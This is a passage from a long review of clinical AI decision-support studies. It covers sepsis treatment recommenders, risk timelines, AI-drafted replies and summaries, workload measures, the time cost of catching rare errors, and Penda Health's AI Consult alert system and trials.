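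The advice may still have changed some choices. Clinicians made the same choice as the majority of attending physicians in 63% of cases without the AI and in 50% with it. Of the 36 AI-assisted decisions that departed from the majority, only six matched the AI completely. The other 30 differed from both, so measuring only full agreement would miss much of the AI's influence. The study was small, so these differences could be due to chance.

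Clinicians also rated cases 1.08 points harder on a seven-point scale when they saw the alternatives than when they had no AI. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the extra evidence made clinicians consider more factors, especially when it conflicted with their own view. One physician had expected the recommendation to depend on a pressure reading, but found a kidney-related blood test on the chart of reasons instead. The physician said that trying to guess the connection took "a little bit more mental energy". The chart could not have explained the connection because it showed only how the system had classified the patient, as did the reasons that Nagendran and colleagues tested.

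Clinicians saw the four versions in a fixed order, starting with no AI and ending with the alternatives. Tiredness may therefore explain some of the added difficulty, and growing familiarity with the screen may explain some of the other changes. Added difficulty also does not necessarily lead to a worse decision, because it may come from considering an option that the clinician would otherwise have missed.

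### Accepting part of a recommendation

The recordings revealed four ways of using the AI:

| Pattern | Clinicians | Use of the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never changed their decision |
| Negotiate | 12 | They accepted some parts and changed, rejected or delayed others |
| Consider | 3 | They either followed it or decided alone, depending on the case |
| Trust | 2 | They followed at least part of it every time |

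Half of the clinicians negotiated. In 14 of their 36 decisions, they accepted the advice on fluid or on the vasopressor but not both. One agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to add some. Another accepted both treatments but wanted to give the fluid first and wait a couple of hours before starting the vasopressor. Clinicians in this group rated the AI's usefulness at 4.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 2.8 among the other clinicians. The patterns did not seem to depend on seniority, and both clinicians in the "trust" group were attending physicians.

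Sivaraman and colleagues consider negotiation the closest of the four to appropriate reliance, because these clinicians saw several reasonable options and could overrule the AI for reasons specific to the patient. However, the system calculates a value for each combination of fluid and vasopressor, so its estimate for a recommended combination does not apply if the clinician keeps the fluid and drops the vasopressor. That plan is a different action with its own value, and starting the vasopressor two hours later is not among the 25 actions. A clinician can improve a recommendation by changing it, but cannot cite the original score as support for the changed plan.

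A clinician editing a longer treatment plan who deletes a follow-up blood test but keeps the drug that required it has approved a plan that nobody proposed. An editable timeline could address this by recalculating the later steps whenever the clinician changes an earlier one. Sivaraman and colleagues propose a related comparison for sepsis, between starting two treatments together and giving them one after the other.

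### Dose steps, timing and bedside information

Many of the complaints were about the form of the advice. The researchers had divided the fluid doses in the records into five levels with similar numbers of cases. Since patients receive little fluid in most four-hour periods, the levels were low. The third level was 75 ml over four hours, which one physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Guidelines for patients with sepsis and low blood pressure typically call for around 30 ml per kilogram of body weight, or 2,100 ml for a 70 kg patient.

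The four-hour steps suited stable patients. For riskier decisions, clinicians wanted to give a treatment, check the response within an hour or two, and decide again. They often treated the vasopressor recommendation as something to reconsider later, which the study's measure of agreement could not record. A plan with a trigger, such as "start a vasopressor if blood pressure has not risen two hours after the fluid", would have been closer to how they work.

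Eleven clinicians said they would next gather information the AI did not have. They would raise the patient's legs to see whether blood flow improved, which helps predict whether fluid will work, or examine the patient with ultrasound. Others mentioned how ill the patient looked. They could not do any of this during the study, so they may have followed the AI more than they would on a ward.

Eight participants expected the advice to match treatment guidelines, which recommend giving fluid before vasopressors. When the AI recommended a vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low, one physician was "rapidly losing faith" in it. Some evidence favours giving vasopressors early, so the physician may have dismissed good advice. The study cannot show whether the advice was good, and the screen displayed nothing that would have helped the physician judge it.

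Clinicians disagreed about the colours that showed what others had done. Some found them reassuring, and one dropped a plan to restart a vasopressor because few others had restarted one in similar cases. Three worried that the colours would steer novices towards common errors. A common choice is not necessarily a good one, which matters particularly in a system meant to improve on usual practice.

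### Risk over time in AICare

More recent systems add predictions to the timeline. AICare, which Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) describe in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, predicts dialysis patients' risk of dying within a year and the risk of early birth for women carrying more than one baby. A language model adds a short written summary with general advice, but the system does not propose a treatment plan.

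The main display is a curve of the patient's predicted risk at each visit. The clinician can add test results to the graph, with larger markers for those that influenced the prediction more, and see the exact values at any visit. The clinician can then check whether a jump in risk followed, say, a fall in haemoglobin.

Sixteen clinicians, 13 in kidney medicine and three in obstetrics, each assessed five patients with AICare and five with a static summary of the record. About half used AICare first.

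| Measure | With AICare | Static summary | Clinicians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 41.6 | 47.5 | 16 | 0.023 |
| Confidence in own assessment (1 to 5) | 3.71 | 3.29 | 16 | 0.018 |
| Time per patient | 118 seconds | 113 seconds | 12 | 0.774 |
| Accuracy | 72.5% | 62.5% | 8 | 0.619 |

In the AICare study, clinicians found the work easier and felt surer of their answers, but the study did not establish that the answers were better. Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among five senior clinicians and fell from 73% to 60% among three junior ones, and either change could be due to chance. Greater confidence without clearly greater accuracy is a mixed result, because a confident clinician has less reason to order another test. The study also tested AICare as a whole, so the lighter workload may not be due to the timeline.

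Clinicians rated AICare's risk curve its most useful feature, at 83 out of 100, but several found the graph messy or overwhelming when it showed more than one test result. The right time axis depended on the specialty. Obstetricians, for example, needed weeks of pregnancy instead of calendar dates. One obstetrician doubted how the system handled missing values, which was reasonable because the model fills some gaps by carrying the last result forward.

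### Forecasts of eyesight

A German research tool comes closer to a full treatment plan. It supports doctors who treat two eye diseases, age-related macular degeneration and diabetic retinopathy, with injections into the eye. Leist, Profitlich and colleagues tested it in *Towards Trustable Intelligent Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a 2025 conference paper.

The tool draws the patient's visual acuity (sharpness of vision), retinal fluid and eye pressure as lines over time, with a vertical mark for each injection. It uses rules based on clinical guidelines to recommend whether to treat and with which drug. A dotted line extends the acuity graph to show the forecast for whichever treatment the doctor selects.

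The recommendations matched past decisions on whether to inject about 60% of the time and on the choice of drug about 85% of the time. Some mismatches may reflect patients who postponed treatment, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. Forecasts of vision one to 12 months ahead were off by 0.22 to 0.27 on average. If the scale is decimal, with 1.0 as normal vision, an error of this size is about the difference between 0.50 and 0.75. Leist and colleagues do not report whether the model was more accurate than simply predicting that vision would stay the same.

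Eleven ophthalmologists at one clinic, nine of them assistant doctors, tried the tool. All 11 made their own decisions before looking at the recommendation, and all at first ignored the forecast. The most senior compared it to "reading coffee grounds". After the researchers explained how the models worked, four trusted the recommendation more, but only one mentioned using the forecast in a decision.

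The doctors most liked seeing the scans and the patient's history in one place, which requires no prediction. Most said the tool would make them more efficient, though nobody timed them.

Leist and colleagues conclude that trust falls as a model's output moves further from its input. Doctors were most willing to trust the outlines that the software drew on scans, then the recommendation, and then the forecast. The time needed to check each output would explain this ranking equally well. A doctor can check an outline against the scan in seconds and a recommendation against the guidelines in minutes, but has to wait months to check a forecast.

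### Why a forecast under each option is a causal claim

Past records only contain what happened to people who received each drug, and doctors had reasons for choosing that drug for them. So when a clinician switches the selected treatment and the dotted line moves, the movement may not mean that this patient would see better with one drug than with the other, though it is natural to read it that way.

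A made-up example with 200 sepsis patients shows how misleading this can be:

| | Deaths with a vasopressor | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Less ill | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 33 of 100 (33%) | 18 of 100 (18%) |

In both severity groups, patients who get the drug die at a lower rate than those who don't. Their overall death rate is higher, though, because doctors gave the drug mostly to the sickest patients. A model that ignored severity would predict that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death.

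The software can compare patients who were similarly ill only if the record includes severity, and the same applies to any other difference between patients. The clinicians who complained that AI Clinician lacked bedside information had therefore also identified a statistical problem. If doctors chose doses partly by how ill a patient looked or how the patient responded to a leg raise, the patients who got different doses also differed in ways that were missing from the model's data. Treatment over time makes the comparison harder, because an earlier dose also affects the measurements that guide the next one.

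Testing the system on old records does not remove the problem. Nobody can observe what would have happened if doctors had followed AI Clinician, so Sivaraman and colleagues estimated it from the patients whose care happened to resemble its advice:

estimated value = sum of (weight × outcome) / sum of weights,

where a patient's weight is larger the more closely the clinicians' actions matched the model's. Their version scored 83.8 on the scale from −100 to 100. But if the patients with large weights were healthier to begin with in some unrecorded way, the score is too high.

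Randomised trials avoid this bias because chance decides who gets which treatment. Running one for every type of patient is rarely practical, so Sivaraman and colleagues propose having experts pick out specific recommendations and test them separately in the patients they apply to. A display could also show clinicians whether a forecast comes from a trial or from past records, and how many similar patients received each option. The researchers' own screen for exploring AI Clinician hides the value of any action that clinicians took five times or fewer in the patient's state. This removes the estimates based on the least data, but adding more records would not correct for a bedside finding that is missing from all of them.

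## How much work checking adds

Every display takes time to read, and some lead to further work. Few studies have timed clinicians checking a complete treatment plan, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as diagnosing eye disease or answering patients' messages.

### Where the work comes from

Reading the metformin plan takes less than a minute, but searching for a newer eGFR takes longer. If the clinician finds the newer result of 28, they have to resolve the discrepancy between the plan and the record, perhaps by repeating the test or asking a colleague about other drugs.

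Editing the plan creates more work. If a clinician removes metformin, the weekly dose increases no longer make sense, the glucose check may need a new date, and any message already drafted for the patient is wrong. Some software also makes clinicians document their reasons for overriding it, which gives tired clinicians an incentive to accept the plan if accepting takes only one click.

Interruptions slow checking. A clinician who takes a phone call after noticing the date of the eGFR may have to start the check again, or may come back mistakenly believing they had finished it.

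Clinicians have to read every plan, but they do most of the other checking only when something looks wrong. A display that makes plans quicker to read can therefore add work overall if it makes clinicians doubt good plans.

### Measures of workload

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Minutes from opening a case to deciding | What the clinician did in that time, and any work that follows |
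| Record-system logs | The time of each click | Thinking, phone calls, and which part of the screen the clinician read |
| NASA-TLX | The clinician's own rating of the task | Whether the effort improved the decision |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest and for how long | Whether the clinician understood or believed what they saw |

NASA-TLX has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. According to NASA, Sandra Hart of its Ames Research Center developed the questionnaire in the 1980s. The overall score is a weighted average:

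workload = sum of (weight × rating) / sum of weights,

where a scale has a larger weight if it contributed more to the load of that particular task. The "raw" version uses a plain average, and some medical studies also drop physical demand.

*NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) surveyed 550 studies and concluded that the workload questionnaire was fairly easy to use and reliably sensitive to changes that matter. People are meant to answer it during the task or immediately afterwards. *Validation of the Raw National Aeronautics and Space Administration Task Load Index* notes that a single score means little without others to compare it with.

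Survey results also depend on who answers. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, the average workload score in a group of emergency departments fell from 72.1 to 31.9 after they introduced an AI scribe. But only 25 of 329 clinicians answered the first survey and 15 answered the second, and the two groups were mostly different people. All 15 in the second group were active users of the scribe, so the result would not have included clinicians who had tried it and given up.

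Because each measure has gaps, *Measurement of Mental Workload in Clinical Medicine* recommends using at least three together: one of the task itself (such as the number of patients seen), one objective measure of workload, and one subjective measure, preferably NASA-TLX. Few studies of AI displays do this. When clinicians in the breast ultrasound experiment saw percentages and tumour locations, they reported more stress but not more mental demand, and the experiment included no physical measure to help interpret the difference.

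### Management decisions with GPT-4

The best evidence on treatment decisions comes from a randomised trial reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025). The trial gave 92 US physicians up to an hour to work through five cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual resources, such as medical reference websites, and half could also use GPT-4. The cases arrived in stages, and the physicians wrote down what they would do at each stage. Graders who did not know which physicians had GPT-4 scored the answers against lists of reasonable actions that experts had agreed on.

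| | With GPT-4 | Usual resources only | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score (0 to 100) | 43.0 | 35.7 | 6.5 points |
| Time per case | 801.5 seconds | 690.2 seconds | 119.3 seconds |
| Cases completed | 178 | 197 | – |

Physicians with GPT-4 made better decisions but took about two minutes longer per case, roughly 17% more. The estimated differences come from a statistical model that allows for variation between physicians and cases, so they differ slightly from what you would get by subtracting one group's result from the other's.

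The extra time does not explain most of the improvement. Across both groups, each additional minute on a case was associated with a score 0.6 points higher, so two minutes would account for only about 1.2 points. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for time, physicians with GPT-4 still scored 5.4 points higher. Adjusting for answer length reduced the advantage to 3.7 points.

Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting GPT-4 may have helped by giving physicians a "time out" to think more about the patient's circumstances. To test this, they propose adding a group whose members pause and consider other factors without using AI.

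It is less clear whether the two minutes improved on GPT-4's own answers. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7, about the same as the physicians who used it. That comparison rests on only 25 GPT-4 answers, so the true difference could be several points in either direction. The scoring also did not penalize wrong answers, so a physician would have gained no points for finding and deleting a bad suggestion. A separate analysis found similar rates of potentially harmful answers in both groups.

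Besides reading and checking GPT-4's replies, the physicians had to write questions for it and compose their own answers. A clinician who receives a finished plan doesn't have to write questions, so the trial can't show how long it takes to review a plan.

### Explanations in eye care

*Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (*Human Factors*, 2026) studies how explanations affect ophthalmologists' efficiency, accuracy and workflow when they diagnose and treat patients. Experiments on narrower eye-care tasks have had conflicting results.

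*The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied 87 optometrists who decided whether to refer patients for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% with AI, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time. Explanations did not improve the optometrists' performance, and explanations generated after the prediction increased over-reliance.

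An earlier version of the paper, *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024), reports that optometrists who saw the AI's recommendation without an explanation decided at least 15% faster than those who also saw one. The explanations did not make the referrals more accurate.

However, explanations can save time. In *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, six ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They were significantly faster with the AI's prediction and explanation than with the prediction alone or no AI. AI also made them more accurate, but the explanation contributed little to that improvement. The two experiments may have had different results because an explanation can help a specialist find the relevant part of an image quickly, whereas an optometrist may have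 to work out what a list of influential features means for a referral. But the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

The treatment studies are no more consistent. In one sepsis study, giving doctors reasons for the doses did not change how long they took. Clinicians in another sepsis study found cases harder when they saw alternative treatments.

### AI-drafted text in everyday use

Field studies show how clinicians fit checking into a normal working day. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of software at UC San Diego Health that drafts replies to patients' messages. Of the 122 physicians, 52 volunteered to use it. The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to start immediately or three weeks later, and compared both groups with the 70 physicians who did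 not take part.

Reading time rose by an estimated 21.8% with the drafts, a small change in absolute terms. In the group that started first, the median went from 26 to 31 seconds per message. Time spent writing replies fell by 5.9%, which could be chance, and the replies became 17.9% longer.

In the logs, reading time ran from when a physician last selected a message to when they clicked to start a reply, so it included reading the draft, deciding whether to use it, and any interruptions.

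Some of that reading was useful. One draft suggested considering an X-ray or physical therapy for a patient's elbow pain. The physician kept only the opening sentence, explained that an X-ray was unlikely to show much without a recent injury, and asked the patient to come in for an examination. The drafts date from 2023. Drafts from newer models may need less correction, but the physician would still have to read each one to know whether it needs any.

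*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that measured time savings from drafted replies were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. In a pilot of AI-written hospital discharge summaries, physicians thought the drafts saved them more than 10 minutes each, but the logged saving was three minutes at most, according to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026). The researchers think that correcting a draft felt like less effort than writing one. However, three of the ten physicians who answered the survey reported a higher cognitive load, according to TechTarget.

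A faster review may also be less thorough. Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, studied clinicians at NYU Langone Health who received short AI summaries of patients' earlier notes. Among the 17 with complete data, the average time spent reviewing a record fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds per visit, a difference that could be due to chance. Six of the 17 took longer. The logs also left out the wait for the software to write a summary.

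In a survey of all 22 clinicians in the pilot, five said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary. Any time this saved came partly from checking less. One summary had wrongly stated that a patient was not taking a blood thinner. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a randomised trial with 284 physicians, which should show the effect on workload more clearly because it has a comparison group.

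The amount of editing is just as ambiguous. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians asked to bring summaries up to a set standard changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the text written by other physicians. The AI's text may have been better, as the study concludes, or its faults may have been harder to notice.

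The clearest time saving comes from a tool that helps staff search patient records. *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues, tested software at Duke Health that answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to its source. Twenty staff completed ten tasks each, half with Scout and half with the record system alone, and had to verify their work when they used Scout. The average time per task was 6.03 minutes with Scout and 9.67 without it. Perceived workload, measured by NASA-TLX, was also lower with Scout. Physicians who did not know which tool had been used rated the results about as accurate, complete and relevant with Scout as without it.

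Duke developed and tested Scout, and the tasks involved gathering information, not approving treatment. Still, the result suggests that source links can save time overall when the alternative is a long search. By contrast, doctors took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's notes than to review shorter notes written by people.

### The cost of catching one more error

If a clinician checked 20 treatment plans a day and a new display added 90 seconds to each one, checking would take 30 more minutes a day.

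Suppose also that 5% of the plans contain a serious error, which is one plan a day, and that the display raises the share of errors the clinician catches from 60% to 70%. The clinician then catches one more error every ten working days. Reading the display takes five hours over those ten days, so the clinician spends five hours for each additional error caught.

The general formula is

time per extra error caught = added time per plan / (error rate × rise in detection rate).

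In the example, each catch takes an average of 90 / (0.05 × 0.10) = 18,000 seconds of checking, or five hours. The number of plans a day affects how often catches happen, but not the average checking time for each one.

The next table keeps the rise in detection at 10 percentage points and changes the other two numbers.

| Plans with a serious error | Display adds 30 seconds | Display adds 90 seconds | Display adds 180 seconds | Working days per extra catch, at 20 plans a day |
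|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 minutes | 2.5 hours | 5 hours | 5 |
| 5% | 1.7 hours | 5 hours | 10 hours | 10 |
| 1% | 8.3 hours | 25 hours | 50 hours | 50 |
| 0.1% | 83 hours | 250 hours | 500 hours | 500 |

When the AI makes fewer errors, the same display requires more checking time for each error caught. If the error rate falls from 5% to 0.1%, that time rises from five hours to 250, even though the display works as well as before. A hospital that chose a display for an early version of a system may need to reconsider it after an upgrade.

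Whether five hours is too much depends on the error and on what else the clinician could have done with the time. Five hours would be worth spending to prevent a death from lactic acidosis, but not to correct the date of a routine eye test. If software could compare the eGFR with the drug label, spending five hours of a doctor's time on the same check would be hard to justify.

The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the display also makes the clinician doubt an extra 5% of the sound plans, and each doubt takes ten minutes to resolve. This adds an average of 28.5 seconds per plan (0.05 × 0.95 × 600), and the time spent per extra catch rises from five hours to about 6.6.

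The rise in detection is the hardest number to obtain. Bedi and colleagues saw a gain of about 10 points when software flagged omissions in summaries, but even that could have been due to chance. If the true gain were 2 points, each extra catch in the original example would take 25 hours, and with no gain the display would only add work.

### Why rare errors are hard to catch

Clinicians probably become less alert as errors become rarer, but the calculation assumes that their alertness stays the same. People who watch for rare signals tend to miss more of them as time goes on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Much of the research on this effect used simple monitoring tasks, such as watching a radar-like screen, so it may not apply fully to reading treatment plans.

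Rare errors also make a clinician's doubts less reliable. In another invented example, a clinician doubts 60% of faulty plans and 10% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, they would doubt:

| Error rate | Faulty plans | Sound plans | Share of doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 24% |
| 0.5% | 3 of 5 | About 100 of 995 | 3% |

At the lower error rate, 97 of every 100 doubts lead to a search that finds nothing wrong. A clinician who learns from this will start to ignore their doubts, including the few that are justified.

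Clinicians are also unlikely to learn from the errors they miss. If the woman in the metformin case takes the drug for three months without obvious harm, nobody may discover that her eGFR was 28 when she started, and her clinician would count the plan as another good one.

### When people bother to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from the right answer, though not always consciously.

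In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that sometimes made mistakes. When the maze was easy, people followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. As mazes became harder, explanations reduced over-reliance, because checking the AI's answer was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further. In another study, people relied less on wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money.

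The last study measured how much money explanations were worth to people. People valued an explanation more when it was easier to understand or when the maze was harder.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task. A long rationale for the metformin plan could have the same problem. If it takes two minutes to read, looking up the kidney results may be just as easy for the clinician.

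A simplified version of the trade-off for treatment plans would be that checking seems worthwhile when

chance of an error × chance of finding it × harm if missed > effort of checking.

Rare errors are a problem even for conscientious people, partly because the chance of an error looks tiny after hundreds of good plans. Checking then seems less worthwhile, though it takes as much effort as before. A display can encourage checking by reducing that effort or by showing that a particular plan is riskier than usual.

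The mazes are an imperfect model of medicine because a treatment plan is much harder to verify than a path. The participants also received the reward themselves, whereas in a clinic the clinician does the checking and the patient suffers most of the harm from a missed error. Professional duty and legal liability give clinicians their own reasons to catch errors, but a clinician with a full waiting room may still feel the time checking takes more than the risk of missing one.

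### Useful effort and wasted effort

Making checking as quick as possible is not always the right goal. If clinicians have to keep reasoning about the decisions they are responsible for, as Parsons and Rodman argue, some of the extra work is necessary. A display that let clinicians approve plans in five seconds would score well on time and NASA-TLX workload, but they might approve plans without thinking about the patient.

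In *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), ophthalmologists considered ways to stop an AI system's answer from anchoring their judgement, such as removing its output from the image. Some expected better accuracy but worse efficiency, and two said they would have to spend more time examining each image themselves. Supporters of oversight want clinicians to do that examination, but in a clinic with a long queue it also makes patients wait longer.

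The argument for effort is limited because some effort does not go into judgement. A clinician is needed to decide whether a patient with failing kidneys should have a different drug, but not to open four screens to find her latest eGFR or to guess why an unexpected blood test appears in a list of reasons. Both kinds of work can receive the same NASA-TLX score.

Several comparisons can help tell useful effort from waste:

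- **Errors caught.** If a display adds time but clinicians catch no more errors and reject just as many good plans, the time is probably wasted.
- **The same time without the display.** The pause-only group that Goh and colleagues propose would show whether the display helps or whether clinicians only needed a moment to think.
- **Where the time goes.** Logs can show whether clinicians opened the kidney results, and eye tracking can show whether they spent the time on a confusing chart instead. In the eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, for example, physicians looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but not significantly more at the explanations.
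- **What software could do instead.** If a program can fetch a result or compare it with a fixed threshold reliably, a clinician's effort is better spent on what the result means for the patient.

For the metformin plan, a display that listed every available eGFR in date order would remove most of the searching. The clinician would still need a minute or two to decide whether to repeat the test, choose another drug, or ask the woman what she prefers.

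## Showing less, later or only when needed

Designers have tried four ways to reduce the work of checking a plan or focus that work where it matters most. They can hide detail until the clinician asks for it, interrupt only for serious problems, ask for the clinician's own plan before showing the AI's, or send only risky plans for full review.

### Detail on request

The shortest version of the metformin plan would be one line, "start metformin 500 mg twice a day", with the reasons, sources and dates behind a button. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) calls this pattern "Hiding Explanations by Default" and cites several systems that use it. Clinicians typically open the explanation when they disagree with the AI. The rationale for hiding it is that when they agree, the AI's answer is enough confirmation and an explanation would only take up time.

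However, a clinician who relies on the same outdated eGFR result as the software would agree with its recommendation of metformin and might never open the panel that shows the date of the result.

It is safer for a panel to open by itself when there is a problem. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a tool that writes reports on diabetes risk and then runs five types of check on them. The results stay in a closed panel if every check passes. If one fails, the panel opens and shows the report's claim next to what the record supports. In one demonstration, the researchers changed a report to say that a patient's fasting glucose was rising, and the panel showed that it was stable according to the record. The clinician doesn't have to decide whether to look, but the panel opens only for problems that its checks can detect. It would stay closed for the metformin plan if none of them tested the age of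 a kidney result.

Clinicians also often don't ask for help that is one click away. In 2024, Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, introduced AI Consult, which at first commented on a visit only when the clinician pressed a button. According to *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns*, clinicians did so in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, though use rose from 4% to 47% in that period. The researchers warn that overconfident clinicians are prone to underuse a tool that gives advice only on request. The button controlled all of the AI's advice, not just the explanations, but a clinician who feels sure of a plan has equally little reason to open an explanation.

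### Three doctors who checked everything

Clinicians can also do the opposite and open everything. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence*, tested software that drafts reports for patients with long-term illnesses on how well they are keeping to their treatment. Each topic has a few sentences on what happened, why it matters and what to do next. The physician can edit the text directly on a single page, with charts beside the sentences they support. The software notes in the draft when data are missing.

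Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts and rated each on 12 measures from 1 to 10, where 5 meant as good as writing the report by hand. The drafts averaged 4.86. Physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the text and found one minor safety concern and no serious ones. The drafts scored lowest on the two measures closest to a treatment plan, with 4.42 for the recommended interventions and 4.62 for identifying critical tasks.

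The design did not appear to save time. Writing a report by hand usually takes at least 15 minutes. The physicians' average rating for time saved was 4.79, not significantly different from 5. One physician's ratings averaged 4.00 and another's 5.38. These ratings are impressions, and the researchers did not report any timings.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to what they call an accountability paradox. Physicians are responsible for the whole report, so they check all of it no matter how accurate the software is. The researchers suggest letting physicians approve one section at a time, or check less where the software is more confident, but they did not test either idea.

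The study's design may also have encouraged complete checking. Physicians had to rate every draft for accuracy and missing data, which is hard to do without reading it all. Fourteen of the 24 cases were urgent, so a full check was sensible anyway. The study had only three physicians reviewing a few reports each, so it cannot show what happens after months of routine use. Still, if a careful clinician opens every panel, hiding detail adds clicks and saves no time.

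### How AI Consult decides when to interrupt

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version of AI Consult that runs in the background of every visit. The clinician writes the plan and the AI checks it, which reverses the usual roles. A separate program that checks an AI-generated plan could raise the same kind of alert.

Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. When a clinician leaves a key field in a patient's record, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o, along with a summary of local guidelines and examples of each type of response. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average.

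| Colour | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concerns | A ringing bell, which they can open or ignore |
| Red | A safety-critical problem | A pop-up that they must acknowledge before continuing |

The grading is meant to prevent alert fatigue, the tendency to ignore alerts after seeing too many of them. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that, early on, red alerts appeared for so many gaps in patients' histories that clinicians could not realistically have acted on them all. Penda relaxed that threshold but still showed red alerts for missing vital signs. Another early fault was that acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next section before it was finished, which could produce another red alert.

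The first design had only red alerts. Penda added yellow alerts for problems that deserved attention but not an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw no alert were waiting in case one was still coming.

The timing of the check also mattered. Penda first tried running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

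### Effects on errors and on red alerts

Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave access to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. In the other half's visits, AI Consult ran without showing its responses, so the researchers could compare alerts between the two groups. The abstract gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

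Independent physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. After a one-month introduction, clinicians with the tool made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors and 12.7% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it. The treatment result amounts to one fewer visit with an error for about every 14 visits.

At first, clinicians did not respond much to red alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert still in place, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and showed each clinician how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they ranked. The share of visits ending with a red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

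Clinicians using the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first response in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were learning from the alerts.

The coaching makes it hard to credit the colours alone for the improvement. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda was still correcting the prompts and the software's speed then, so the later improvement could have come from better software, the coaching or both.

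Some of the improvement may also have been in the notes rather than the care. The physicians judged visits from the written record, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes. A clinician under pressure to clear red alerts might add a missing detail without treating the patient differently. The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained a treatment error. Employees of Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

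Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 minutes without it. If the whole difference was due to the tool, clinicians spent roughly an extra three-quarters of an hour for each treatment error avoided, though that time also helped reduce other kinds of error.

The alerts still annoyed some users. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

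### A trial of patient outcomes

A later trial did not find healthier patients, although fewer errors on paper should eventually lead to them. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

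The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment mattered partly because the two groups were spread unevenly. For example, one clinic had 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's.

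The trial was large enough to detect a drop in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller one. Expert reviewers rated treatment plans made with AI Consult as more appropriate. Many patients had infections and other short-term illnesses, so a better plan may have made little difference within two weeks. Median consultation time was 11 minutes in both groups, which suggests that the tool does not always lengthen visits as much as it did in the earlier study.

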